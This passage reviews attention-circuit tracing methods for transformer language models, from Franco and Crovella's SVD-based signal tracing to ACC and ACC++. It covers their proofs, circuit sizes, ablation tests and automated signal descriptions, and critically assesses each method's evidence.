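5. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the $u_k$ at the destination token and along the $v_k$ at the source token.
6. For each of the two tokens, keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution.
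7. Return to step 3 with each of those heads, treating the token it wrote to as its destination.

The branches end at heads that spread their attention, attend to the first token, or have no earlier heads to trace. Franco and Crovella call a head "firing" when it passes the 50% test. A head can fire on only one source token for each destination token because its weights sum to one.

The measure in step 5 is, for the destination side,

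$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\,(u_k \cdot o)$$

where $S$ is the set of signal terms and $o$ is the earlier head's output at that token. The source side uses $v_k$ in place of $u_k$. Taking the square root divides each singular value equally between the two tokens. The signs need some care, since flipping both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the term in the score unchanged but reverses its part of $c$. Franco and Crovella therefore point every $u_k$ in the direction that gives the destination token a positive coordinate. They also rescale $o$ by the factor that layer normalisation applies to the token.

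If an earlier head had written two of the three units along $u_2$ in the table, its contribution would be $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8, but its exact share of the score would be 8. These differ because $c$ leaves out the other token's coordinate. When the signal has only one direction, every head's contribution is off by the same factor, so the ranking is still right. When it has several, the ranking can differ from the exact one, which would give more weight to directions where the other token has a larger coordinate.

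The procedure gets all its data from one forward pass per prompt, and the rest is linear algebra. Franco and Crovella therefore traced 256 prompts with 256 passes, far fewer than path patching requires. They used the 15 sentence templates from the 2022 study with 106 names, in both possible orders.

### How many directions the heads used

The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer out of a possible 64, and often only two or three. The number varied between heads in ways that broadly fit their known roles.

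Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one term. This is compatible with the earlier finding that no single term dominates the link from 4.11 to induction head 5.5, because the two results concern different matrices. The QK matrix of head 4.11 may need only one pair of directions to detect that two tokens are adjacent. Its OV matrix has to pass on which token the head found, which takes far more information.

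Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six terms. Name mover 9.9 used more, but it often reused the same ones, and 12 of them appeared in at least 100 firings. Franco and Crovella measured how much of each token's vector lay in the space spanned by the source directions of those 12 terms. The average length of that part cleanly separated the names in the prompts from the other words. Head 9.9 therefore seems to detect names in general through these directions, while the inhibition heads influence which name it attends to.

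Duplicate-token head 3.0 was the exception, with a broad set of terms. It detects whether two tokens are the same, so it has to compare them along most of the directions it can read. If it compared only three, any two words that matched in those three would count as duplicates. Franco and Crovella expected this result, and their hypothesis covers only heads that detect something low-dimensional. This limit makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a researcher could explain away any head with a broad signal by redescribing its task. The explanation is fair for head 3.0, because Wang and colleagues had identified its role two years earlier by other means.

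To check whether the IOI prompts caused the sparsity, Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 on text from The Pile, a large collection of general training text. They used the first 21 tokens of each of its first 256 entries, which made the two datasets similar in size. There were again few signal terms.

These counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they may appear, because the noise rule tends to yield few signal terms even when the terms are random. Suppose that a score is the sum of 64 independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the sum is one standard deviation above its mean, removing the four or so largest draws brings the sum of the rest down to zero, so the rule would yield about four signal terms. At two standard deviations, it would yield about nine. The paper does not compare its counts with such a baseline. Real terms may not behave like normal draws, but a count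 below 20 does not by itself distinguish a sparse score from an ordinary one.

The consistency of the terms is better evidence. Head 8.6 used nearly the same six terms across the prompts on which it fired, whereas random terms would differ from one prompt to the next. When the four heads above were not firing, each also used a small, consistent set of terms, completely different from the set it used when firing. Franco and Crovella also observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire. A head's score seems to reflect a balance between a few large positive terms and a few large negative ones, and the tracing method follows only the positive terms.

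### Which upstream heads the filter removes

The method was meant to solve the problem that nearly every upstream head appears to contribute to a given score. Franco and Crovella tested this on name movers 9.9 and 10.0 by calculating each earlier head's contribution with all 64 directions and again with only the signal directions. With all 64, many heads had high contributions and the known inhibition heads did not stand out. With only the signal directions, most heads in the middle layers no longer had high contributions, and head 8.6 was clearly visible for both name movers. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 also became visible for one of them.

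The paper does not include the fourth inhibition head, 8.10, among the heads it picks out here or the three inhibition heads it names in the interconnected top layers of the trace. Merullo and colleagues had steered 9.9 through 8.10, while editing the chosen term in 7.3 had little effect. The two methods therefore lead to different conclusions about which inhibition heads matter most. A contribution depends on what a head wrote on these prompts, whereas the weight edit measured how much 9.9's attention changed when one term was removed.

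The difference was larger over a complete trace. When Franco and Crovella followed all 64 directions from the name movers back to the first layers, the result lacked most of the heads from the 2022 circuit and almost all of the contributions to source tokens. The worst errors involved connections between early and late layers.

### Agreement with the 2022 circuit

The filtered trace from the 256 prompts is a graph of heads and tokens, in which thicker connections have larger total contributions. Franco and Crovella left out connections that appeared fewer than 65 times. To compare the graph numerically with the 2022 circuit of Wang and colleagues, they kept only connections that appeared more than 170 times. This smaller graph contained 21 heads, 11 of them from the circuit, so its precision was 0.52. Ten of the circuit's 26 heads could not have appeared in a trace that starts from the name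 movers. Eight of these are backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail, and two are heads that lower the correct answer's score. The graph therefore contained 11 of the 16 heads it could have included, a recall of 0.69.

The three name movers were given as starting points, so counting them as discoveries overstates the method's accuracy. If all three are among the 11, as seems likely, excluding them leaves 18 candidates, which include eight of the other 13 heads the trace could have found. That lowers the precision to 0.44 and the recall to 0.62. Choosing 18 heads at random from the 118 other heads in the first ten layers would find about two of the 13, so the agreement is still well above chance.

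Some of the ten extra heads may be real parts of the computation. Franco and Crovella point to head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave" in the standard example) and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Removing its signals affected the model's performance on the task, so the 2022 study probably missed this component. They also describe head 4.3, which attends to the preposition at the end of the prompt and the word before it.

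The trace also covers the source side of the name movers' attention. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the queries because they thought the keys at the first mention of "Mary", which comes early in the sentence, probably contained little information specific to the task. Franco and Crovella found heads very early in the model that write to that token in the directions the name movers read. The two accounts are consistent if these early heads mark "Mary" as a name, which would be useful on any prompt with names in it.

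They also found several parallel routes through layers 7, 8 and 9. The 2022 study had inferred such redundancy by disabling heads. A trace can show the routes directly because it is run with every head working.

### Removing and doubling the signals

Franco and Crovella tested whether the model uses the directions in the trace, since agreement with an earlier circuit can't establish this. They edited individual connections and measured the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". For each edit, they projected the upstream head's output onto the downstream head's signal directions, then either subtracted the result (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting).

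Each edit was made both globally and locally. A global edit changes the upstream head's output, which may affect every later component that reads those directions. A local edit changes only what the downstream head receives. The local edit is a more specific test of the connection between the two heads, because the global edit also changes whatever else the upstream head does with the same signal.

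With some exceptions, ablating a connection made the model worse at the task and boosting it made the model better. Connections with larger contributions generally had larger effects. Seeing both effects is useful evidence, because damage to the residual stream could explain a drop in performance but is unlikely to explain an improvement.

The edits were also small. There were typically fewer than 20 signal directions in the 768-dimensional space. A local edit generally rotated the residual stream by less than 2.6 degrees (a cosine similarity above 0.999) and typically changed its length by less than 1%.

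As controls, Franco and Crovella repeated the edits with the same number of singular directions, drawn at random from those outside the signal. This is a stricter comparison than using arbitrary directions in the residual stream, because the downstream head can read all of the control directions. However, the controls match the edits only in the number of directions, not in how much of the vector they remove. The noise rule also guarantees that the terms outside the signal add up to zero or less, so a random selection of them should contribute little to the attention score. The controls are therefore more informative about the model's answer, which the rule does not use.

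Some global edits had more effect than the corresponding local ones, presumably because several connections shared the signal. In other cases the local edit had more effect, perhaps because components in between had altered the signal before it arrived. Globally ablating all the connections leaving heads 0.9 and 0.11 did substantial damage, and more for both heads together than for either alone. Ablating them locally did less damage, which Franco and Crovella take as a sign of redundant routes. More generally, ablations on parallel routes often had additive effects, while those along a single chain often did not.

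Head 9.6 was the main exception. Locally ablating the signals to its query lowered its attention score, as expected, but the model then favoured "Mary" more strongly. Boosting the signals had the opposite effect. The improvement was proportional to the loss of attention and disappeared when the edits were global. Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers, although Wang and colleagues had found that it copies names and directly supports the right answer. Other heads might have compensated for the loss, but they would have had to overcompensate for the model to improve. Whatever the explanation, a signal can cause a head to attend to a token without helping the model choose it.

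### What the trace leaves out

The trace includes only attention heads. This is a serious omission in GPT-2, because Wang and colleagues found that the model could not perform the IOI task at all when they disabled every feedforward layer after the first. The 70% threshold can hide how much is missing because it applies to the total contribution of the earlier heads. Even if a feedforward layer wrote most of a signal, the procedure would still return a set of heads that meets the threshold. A later version of the method by Franco and colleagues includes feedforward layers and embeddings as possible causes.

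The trace also omits attention to the first token. Heads often put most of their weight there when they have nothing useful to move, so Franco and Crovella excluded these cases as uninformative about the task. As a result, the trace can explain why a head attended to "Mary" but not why another head did nothing, even though earlier components may have caused that too. The trace also omits heads that divide their attention between several tokens, because they fail the 50% test. Franco and Crovella see no conceptual obstacle to including these heads, but expect the causes of their attention to be harder to identify.

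The noise rule also uses only one token pair at a time, so it cannot filter out contributions that softmax cancels. Suppose the head in the table had a second source token, also with a coordinate of 2 along $v_2$. Term 2 would then add 12 to both scores and have no effect on how the head divides its attention between the two tokens. The rule would still select term 2 as the signal, and the trace would continue to the heads that wrote it.

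## Finding a small set of causes for one attention decision

An upstream component that raises every source token's score equally cannot explain why a head attended to one token over the others. In their 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella therefore measure each token's score relative to the scores of the other source tokens. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), still relies on the SVD of the QK matrix and a single forward pass. It adds a guarantee that, without the causes it selects, the head would have given the token no more than an equal share of its attention.

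### The problem as a counterfactual

When a head attends from one destination token to one source token, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of upstream components, $M$, and the smallest subspace, $C$, such that the head would not have attended to this pair if the components in $M$ had not written to $C$.

A researcher can check a proposed answer without a second prompt. They subtract what the components in $M$ wrote along the directions in $C$, keep the rest of the head's input, and recalculate the attention weights.

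Deciding whether a head "would not have attended" to a token requires a cut-off for the attention weight. The guarantee uses an equal share, which is $1/m$ for a destination token with $m$ source tokens, or about 7% when $m$ is 15. The 2024 trace excluded weights of 50% or less, whereas the new guarantee also covers heads that divide their attention among several tokens.

### Relative attention

Softmax puts every source token's score in the denominator of every weight, so the components' contributions to a weight do not simply add up. Franco and Crovella replace the weight with relative attention, which is the pair's score minus the mean score of the other source tokens:

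$$c_{ds} = A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne s} A'_{dj}$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so contributions to it add up, and anything that raises all the scores equally contributes zero. Whenever the attention weight is above $1/m$, relative attention is positive, but the converse does not always hold.

The proof is short. Let $a_j$ be the score of source token $j$ after the division by 8, as it enters the softmax.

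1. If token $s$ has a weight above $1/m$, then $e^{a_s}$ is larger than the average of all $m$ exponentials. It must then also be larger than the average over the other $m-1$ tokens.
2. The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average. Therefore $e^{a_s} > e^{\bar a}$, where $\bar a$ is the mean of the other tokens' $a_j$.
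3. The exponential function always increases, so $a_s > \bar a$. Multiplying by 8 gives $c_{ds} > 0$.

The causal claim uses the contrapositive of the same statement. If an intervention lowers relative attention to zero or below, the weight is at most $1/m$.

### Choosing directions, then components

If $\bar x$ is the average vector of the other source tokens, relative attention equals $x_d^\top \Omega\,(x_s - \bar x)$. The SVD splits it into 64 terms, just as it splits a score:

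$$c_{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)\,\big(v_k \cdot (x_s - \bar x)\big)$$

ACC chooses the directions first. It takes the smallest set of terms that add up to at least the total relative attention. The terms left over then sum to zero or less, so this is the 2024 noise rule applied to relative attention instead of the raw score. A made-up head with three directions and three source tokens shows the difference:

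| Direction | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Score for "went" | Relative attention to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The 2024 rule would keep all three directions, because each one adds to the score for "Mary". ACC keeps only direction 2, which contributes 9 to a total of 8.

The residual stream is the sum of what the components wrote, so each component has a share of the relative attention in the chosen directions. ACC then selects the smallest set of components whose shares add up to at least the total. Suppose four components contributed 5, 4, 2 and −2 along direction 2 at the destination token. ACC would select the first two, whose shares add up to 9. Subtracting what they wrote along direction 2 lowers relative attention from 8 to −1 and the weight on "Mary" from 57% to 31%, just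 under an equal share.

The same argument works for any head and prompt. The selected shares add up to at least the total, and relative attention is linear, so subtracting them always leaves zero or less. The attention weight is then at most $1/m$, provided the layer normalisation factors stay the same. In this sense, Franco and Crovella can call the relationship between signals and attention provable.

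The proof also works for any other set of perpendicular directions that spans the space the head reads, so it is not evidence that singular directions are special. If ACC could use any direction, the smallest subspace would always have one dimension. For fixed source tokens, relative attention is the dot product of $x_d$ with the vector $\Omega(x_s - \bar x)$, so removing enough of $x_d$ along that vector is always sufficient. But the vector changes with every prompt, so it would reveal little about how the head works in general. Restricting the search to singular directions makes the number of dimensions informative, because the same 64 pairs are available on every prompt.

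Because ACC chooses the smallest subspace before it chooses components, it can also list more causes than necessary. Suppose that the total relative attention is 10 and three directions contribute 11, 9 and −10. ACC keeps only the first. If 11 components each contributed one point along that direction, ACC would need ten of them. But one of those components might also have contributed all 9 points along the second direction. If $C$ included both directions, that component alone would account for the total.

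For models that rotate queries and keys by position, such as Pythia and Gemma, ACC used a different QK matrix for each distance between the two tokens, according to Franco and colleagues. This let Franco and Crovella study models that Merullo and colleagues could not handle cleanly. However, a head's singular directions can then differ between a token three places back and one four places back, which makes it harder to tell whether the head responded to the same feature in both cases.

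### The cost of averaging the competitors

A token can have positive relative attention and still get a small weight. Suppose four source tokens have scores of 10, 4, −8 and −8 after division by 8. The last three scores average −4, so relative attention to the first token is 14 on this scale. The table shows what happens if only the first score falls.

| Cut to the first score | First score | Attention weight | Relative attention |
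|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.8% | 14 |
| 7.1 | 2.9 | 25% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.8% | 4 |
| 14 | −4 | 0.03% | 0 |

Cutting the first score by about 7.1 is enough to bring the weight down to an equal share, but ACC continues until it has removed 14. If every component contributed one point to that score, removing eight would end the attention, but ACC would list 14.

The excess depends on how uneven the competing scores are. If the other three tokens all scored −4, a cut of exactly 14 would bring the weight to 25%, and ACC would remove no more than the decision required. Relative attention is also exact when there is only one competitor. ACC removes too much when one competitor scores much higher than the others, because the average counts all competitors equally while softmax depends mostly on the highest-scoring one.

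Averaging can also undervalue a real cause. Suppose "Mary" and "John" receive almost all of a head's attention on a 15-token prompt. Raising the score of "Mary" by 6 has the same effect on the weights as lowering the score of "John" by 6. But the first change adds 6 to the relative attention to "Mary", while the second adds only 6/14, or about 0.43. This could matter for IOI, where the inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John". If they do so mainly by lowering the score of "John", ACC will tend to rank them too low.

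The proof is still valid in all of these cases, because it shows only that the selected set is large enough, not that every member is necessary. Franco and colleagues later found that they could omit many of ACC's components and still lower the weight below their chosen threshold. They concluded that the linear stand-in had added spurious components, and their next method works with the softmax directly.

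### Circuits for individual prompts

Franco and Crovella traced circuits as they had in their 2024 work, by repeating the method on each upstream head they found. They did this for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Besides IOI, the tasks were Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, and Gender Pronoun, in which it chooses a pronoun to match a name.

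Franco and Crovella report that the signal subspaces consistently had very few dimensions. Like the 2024 counts, this is only weak evidence for narrow channels, because both use a kind of selection rule that picks few terms even when the terms are random.

The circuits as a whole were not small. Franco and colleagues give these average sizes for ACC's circuits on single prompts:

| Task | Model | Nodes | Connections |
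|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 639 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 354 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 7,086 |
| Gender Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 263 |
| Gender Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 132 |
| Gender Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 806 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 594 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 177 |

GPT-2 small has only 157 components (144 heads, 12 feedforward layers and the embedding), so 205 nodes must include some components more than once, at different tokens. On IOI, the GPT-2 circuits have about three connections per node, and the Gemma circuits have about ten. A few causes per decision can therefore add up to thousands of connections over a full trace, far more than a person could inspect for one sentence. It is unclear how much of the increase in Gemma comes from a more complicated computation and how much from the linear stand-in.

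Franco and Crovella compared ACC's circuits with the first circuit reported for each combination of task and model, measuring precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two. ACC matched these reference circuits about as well as three established methods did: ACDC, edge attribution patching (a gradient-based approximation), and edge pruning (which learns which connections to keep). ACC did so without counterfactual prompts, which is good evidence that it can save a lot of work.

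The comparison is weaker as evidence that ACC's circuits are correct, since the references have the same limits as the 2022 circuit. The overlap scores also seem insensitive to unnecessary nodes. The successor method's GPT-2 circuits for IOI averaged 85 nodes, less than half as many as ACC's, yet Franco and colleagues found that the method matched the references about as well as ACC did.

### Editing the signals

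The proof covers a head's attention but not the model's answer, so Franco and Crovella also edited the signals during IOI and measured the effect on performance. The edits changed performance even though they barely changed the direction of the residual stream.

As with the 2024 edits, this makes general damage an unlikely explanation. It does not completely rule out an artificial effect, because a vector can keep almost the same overall direction while taking an unusual value along the few directions that a head reads. Comparing the results with random edits helps check for this. When Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment with the successor method, removing or boosting its signals changed IOI performance substantially in the same three models, while doing the same to random signals had a much weaker effect.

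These interventions show that at least some of the signals matter for the task, but they cannot show that every connection in a circuit matters, because a few signals could account for most of the change.

### Control signals and attention sinks

The first token, which the 2024 trace left out, is usually an attention sink, a token that receives heavy attention although it carries little content. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, and a sink lets it do so without adding much to the residual stream. ACC can analyse this attention like any other, and Franco and Crovella report that the method exposes "control signals" responsible for sinks.

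On IOI prompts, they found these control signals in the source tokens in GPT-2 small and in the destination tokens in Gemma-2 2B. A source-side signal makes the tokens that might attend to the sink more likely to do so, while a destination-side signal has this effect only for a particular token.

GPT-2's bias terms may help explain the difference. Its query bias adds the same fixed vector to the query of every destination token. A source token whose key matches that vector gets a higher score from every destination token, whatever it contains. Since the bias doesn't come from any upstream component, a trace would find the relevant components only on the source side. Gemma-2 has no such bias, so the part of the query that matches the sink's key has to come from the destination token's own vector. This explanation fits the two results, but two models are not enough to test it, and they differ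 in many other ways.

A source-side signal at the first token can explain only part of a sink's behaviour. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the first token's vector is the same however the sentence continues. The signal can give heads a default place to attend, but whether a particular head attends there at "to" and not at "gave" must depend on the destination token or on the scores of the competing source tokens. Destination-side signals could determine this directly, since they can vary from one token to the next.

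The 2025 paper also describes a "surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". Later heads all read the same residual stream, so one component could influence many heads' use of the sink at once, without the heads exchanging information. The evidence for control signals comes from short sentences with a repeated name, and sinks in longer, more varied text may depend on other signals.

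## Pairing each upstream component with one direction

ACC first chooses directions and then looks for the components that wrote in them. Its successor, ACC++, chooses both together by treating what one component wrote along one singular direction as a separate possible cause. It also uses the attention weight that softmax produces instead of relative attention. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) introduced ACC++ in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and used it to trace thousands of prompts one at a time. A later revision of the paper dropped "Highly" from the title.

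### The candidates

The method starts by listing candidate signals. For component $c$ and direction $k$, the destination-side candidate is the part of the component's output that lies along $u_k$:

$$s_{c,k} = (u_k \cdot o_{c,d})\, u_k$$

The source-side version uses $v_k$ and the component's output at the source tokens. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 118 upstream components and 64 directions, which gives 7,552 candidates on each side. The 118 components include the input embedding, which the paper defines as an upstream component. The paper's count of 10,296 possible connections in GPT-2 excludes the embedding. Without it, head 9.9 would have 7,488 candidates on each side.

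Each candidate becomes a row in a table with one column per source token. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of points that candidate $i$ adds to the score of source token $j$, after the division by 8. The rows sum exactly to the head's scores.

Listing the pairs separately fixes a weakness in ACC, which had to select a set of directions before evaluating components. In ACC++, a large signal along any direction has its own row and can be removed first.

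The finer split also has a drawback. Suppose a component adds 20 points to a score along one direction and subtracts 19 along another. Deleting its whole output would lower the score by only one point, but ACC++ can select the first part as a major cause and leave the second in place. This selection is reasonable if the head responds to two separate features. But if the component wrote a single feature that lies between the two singular directions, the 20 points are an artefact of where the SVD divided it.

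### Scoring candidates by their effect on the true weight

There are far too many subsets of 7,552 candidates to test them all, so ACC++ ranks the candidates first. It uses Integrated Gradients, a general attribution technique from 2017. The idea is to scale all the head's scores down to zero, where every source token gets an equal share of attention, and then raise them gradually to their real values. At each point along the way, the method calculates how sensitive the weight on the chosen token is to each candidate's row, and it adds up the results:

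$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on source token $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$, and $s$ is the token whose attention needs explaining. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral in 64 steps.

The bracket is the amount the candidate adds to the chosen token's score minus the average amount it adds across all tokens, with more weight given to tokens that receive more attention. A candidate that adds 50 points to every score therefore gets zero. The values for all the candidates add up to the difference between the token's actual attention weight and an equal share, so each value is one candidate's portion of the difference to be explained.

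Integrated Gradients also gives more credit than relative attention does to components that lower a strong competitor's score. Suppose a prompt has 15 source tokens, and "Mary" has a score of 8, "John" has 6 and the rest have 0. Under relative attention, a component that lowers "John" by one point gets only 7% as much credit as a component that raises "Mary" by one point. Under Integrated Gradients, it gets about 56% as much. Integrated Gradients should therefore credit the inhibition heads more fairly.

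### Removing candidates until the attention drops

ACC++ then removes candidates one at a time, from highest value to lowest, and recalculates the attention weight after each removal. It stops once the weight falls below a threshold τ, and the removed candidates are the explanation.

The values stay fixed, although removing one signal can change how much the others matter. Franco and colleagues tried recalculating them after every step and got worse circuits. The procedure is greedy, so it finds a small set of signals whose removal ends the attention, but not necessarily the smallest one. It handles redundancy better than patching one component at a time. If four heads write the same information and any one of them would be enough, the procedure continues until it has removed all four.

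The destination and source cases are separate searches. In the destination case, ACC++ removes what a component wrote along $u_k$ at the destination token and leaves the keys unchanged. In the source case, it keeps the query fixed and removes what the component wrote along $v_k$ at every source token. This includes tokens that received little attention, because softmax normalizes scores across source tokens, so a component may have raised the weight on "Mary" by writing something at "John". Each search ends when removing its own set brings the weight below τ. A circuit therefore contains two sufficient explanations for every attention decision, one for the query and one for the keys.

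Franco and colleagues set τ to $2.5/m$ for a token with $m$ source tokens, which is about 17% when $m$ is 15. To choose the 2.5, they multiplied every attention weight in their datasets by $m$ and plotted the cumulative distribution. The curves for all three models bent at around 2.5, with nearly uniform attention below the bend and unusually concentrated attention above it. They use the same threshold to decide which attention weights are large enough to trace. At the first two tokens of a prompt, $2.5/m$ is greater than 1, so attention from those tokens is never large enough to trace.

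The choice of τ affects how many components the explanation lists. In the earlier example with scores of 10, 4, −8 and −8, ACC listed 14 components, although removing eight was enough to bring the first token down to an equal share. Removing six is enough to reach τ, which is 62.5% for four source tokens. Most of this saving comes from using the true weight, and the rest comes from stopping earlier. The researchers used a lower threshold of $1.5/m$ for a later experiment in several languages, and they leave finding a better way to set the threshold to future work.

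### One QK matrix for every position

Bias terms and rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by position, complicate the formula $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$. ACC++ moves both into the token vectors, so each head needs only one matrix and one SVD instead of a separate pair for each distance between tokens.

In GPT-2, a head adds a bias $b_Q$ of 64 numbers to every query. If some 768-dimensional vector produces exactly $b_Q$ when it passes through the query matrix, adding that vector to the token has the same effect as adding the bias to the query. The pseudoinverse of the matrix, written $W_Q^\dagger$, supplies such a vector, and the key bias works the same way:

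$$A'_{ds} = (x_d + c_d)^\top\, \Omega\, (x_s + c_s), \qquad c_d^\top = b_Q^\top W_Q^\dagger, \qquad c_s = (W_K^\dagger)^\top b_K$$

For rotary encoding, let $R_d$ and $R_s$ be the rotations for the two positions. The score is then

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top W_Q R_d R_s^\top W_K^\top x_s = (x_d^\top M_d)\,\Omega\,(M_s x_s)$$

with $M_d = W_Q R_d W_Q^\dagger$ and $M_s = (W_K^\dagger)^\top R_s^\top W_K^\top$. The rotation now acts on each token before the comparison, and $\Omega$ is the same everywhere. Pythia has both biases and rotations, and the two steps combine.

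The algebra requires $W_Q^\dagger W_Q$ to be the identity matrix, and likewise for the keys. This is true only when the 64 columns of each matrix are linearly independent (full column rank). Otherwise, some queries could not be produced by any token vector. The calculation also becomes unreliable if the columns are nearly dependent, so Franco and colleagues checked each matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. It was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually much lower. The assumption is safe for these models, but other models would need the same check.

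With rotary encoding, the score for two given vectors depends only on the distance between their tokens. But once the rotation is folded in, how that score divides among the 64 directions also depends on the tokens' absolute positions, which $M_d$ and $M_s$ use. Moving both tokens ten places later leaves the total unchanged but can shift part of it from one singular direction to another. The same direction number can therefore refer to different directions in the residual stream on prompts of different lengths. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use rotary encoding.

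### How much smaller the circuits became

Like the earlier traces, a full trace starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and works backwards from head to head. Franco and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with ACC++ instead of ACC. The table shows the average number of connections in a circuit for one IOI prompt.

| Model | ACC | ACC++ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
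| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 33 times |
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 4.1 times |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 2.4 times |

The paper's summary range of 2× to 10× fits the reductions in the two smaller models but greatly understates the reduction in Gemma. Gemma's circuits had about 11 times as many connections as GPT-2's with ACC, but have only 1.4 times as many with ACC++. Most of Gemma's apparent complexity therefore came from the earlier method rather than the model's computation, though the looser threshold may account for part of the drop.

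The signals also have fewer dimensions. Franco and colleagues counted the singular directions each connection used and found that between 46% and 82% of signals, depending on the task and model, used only one. The lowest figure is for Gemma on IOI, where 18% of signals needed five or more directions, so the paper's remark that the vast majority have one dimension is too strong for that case. These counts are better evidence of narrow channels than ACC's, because ACC++ lets each component use a different direction instead of imposing one subspace on all of them. But a greedy search that removes one direction at a time and stops as soon as it can will still tend to report narrow signals.

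The smaller circuits still matched previously published circuits about as well as ACC's did. But the paper compares them with circuits from other methods only for GPT-2, and it shows the results as charts, so the exact differences are hard to read.

The edits to ACC++ signals covered three sets of connections in the IOI circuit: from previous-token heads to induction heads, from induction heads to inhibition heads, and from inhibition heads to name movers. These edits had more effect than random edits in every model. The charts show changes on the scale of 5% of the model's original performance for Gemma, 25% for GPT-2 and 50% for Pythia. The effect may be smaller in Gemma because it has more redundant routes, or because the three sets capture less of how it performs the task.

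Tracing one prompt takes five to ten seconds on ordinary processors for the two small models, and about a minute on a data-centre GPU for Gemma.

### Describing the signals in words

A typical circuit has over a hundred signals, too many to interpret by hand across thousands of prompts. Franco and colleagues therefore adapted an automatic procedure that Paulo and colleagues had developed for the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. It has three steps:

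1. Search a sample of 10,000 documents from The Pile for the token pairs that most strongly activate the signal.
2. Give these passages to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Mix the strongest passages with random ones, and ask a second model, Gemma-3-27B, whether the description fits each passage.

They ran this on the signals from 100 IOI prompts in each model, more than 50,000 signals in all. It took about five days on four GPUs, so describing the signals takes far more compute than finding them.

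| Signals | Median accuracy | Median precision | Median recall | Share passing the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 31% |

The median accuracy for SAE features was 0.76, which Franco and colleagues took from Paulo and colleagues rather than measuring it themselves. GPT-2's signals come fairly close, which is impressive because ACC++ doesn't train anything to make its directions interpretable. Gemma's signals are not far above 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing on an even mix of passages.

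If half the passages were random, the median precision and recall imply that the judge accepted a typical GPT-2 description for about 85% of the strongest passages and 40% of the random ones. For Gemma, the figures are about 80% and nearly 60%. The descriptions usually fit the passages they came from, but many are so broad that they also fit a lot of unrelated text.

The last column of the table comes from Fisher's exact test, which Franco and colleagues used to check whether the judge accepted a description more often for the strongest passages than for random ones. They then adjusted the results so that no more than about 5% of the signals they labelled interpretable would be false discoveries. A signal that passes has a description related to what activates it, but the description may be vague or only partly right. The researchers say that the test separates signal from noise and does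 not measure the quality of an interpretation.

Passing also doesn't show that the description explains what the signal did on the IOI prompt. The passages come from other text, and no experiment changed the described property to see whether the head's attention would change too. A failure is equally hard to interpret, since the signal might represent something real that the first model failed to describe.

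The search for passages works best for signals that directly favour one source token, because it looks for token pairs whose attention score the signal raises. A signal can also matter because it lowers the score of a competing token. ACC++ accounts for this when it selects signals, but the description step may miss it. Franco and colleagues expect the result to favour simple features of words and syntax. Language models produce both the descriptions and their scores, and the later version of the paper recommends that people check the descriptions before relying on them.

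### One task, several circuits

Earlier IOI studies averaged over many prompts and described one circuit per model. To find out whether the prompts share a circuit, Franco and colleagues created 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence wordings, using both orders of the names for each wording. In the standard example, the right answer, "Mary", comes first. The other order would begin "When John and Mary". They traced each prompt that the model completed correctly.

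They compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the two circuits' combined elements that appear in only one of them. An element could be a component, a connection, or a connection together with the singular direction it used. The groups were most distinct with the third definition, so prompts that used much the same heads still differed in which signals passed between those heads.

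GPT-2's circuits split into two groups by name order. Pythia is about the same size, but its circuits grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma's circuits did not clearly group by either factor.

The average distances suggest a smaller difference than separate circuits would produce. In GPT-2, two circuits with the same name order were only 2–4% closer than two circuits chosen from the whole dataset. Name order may therefore produce a consistent difference in a fairly small part of each circuit, while most of the variation has other causes. Circuits with the same wording were 1–15% closer than average in GPT-2 and 8–22% closer in Pythia.

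Token position may also help explain Pythia's grouping. Each wording puts the names and the final "to" at particular positions, and swapping the names doesn't change those positions. Rotary encoding makes the division among singular directions depend on position, so some circuits may look different only because the same information appears under different direction numbers. This cannot explain everything, because the average number of components in Pythia also varied with the wording, from 61 to 108.

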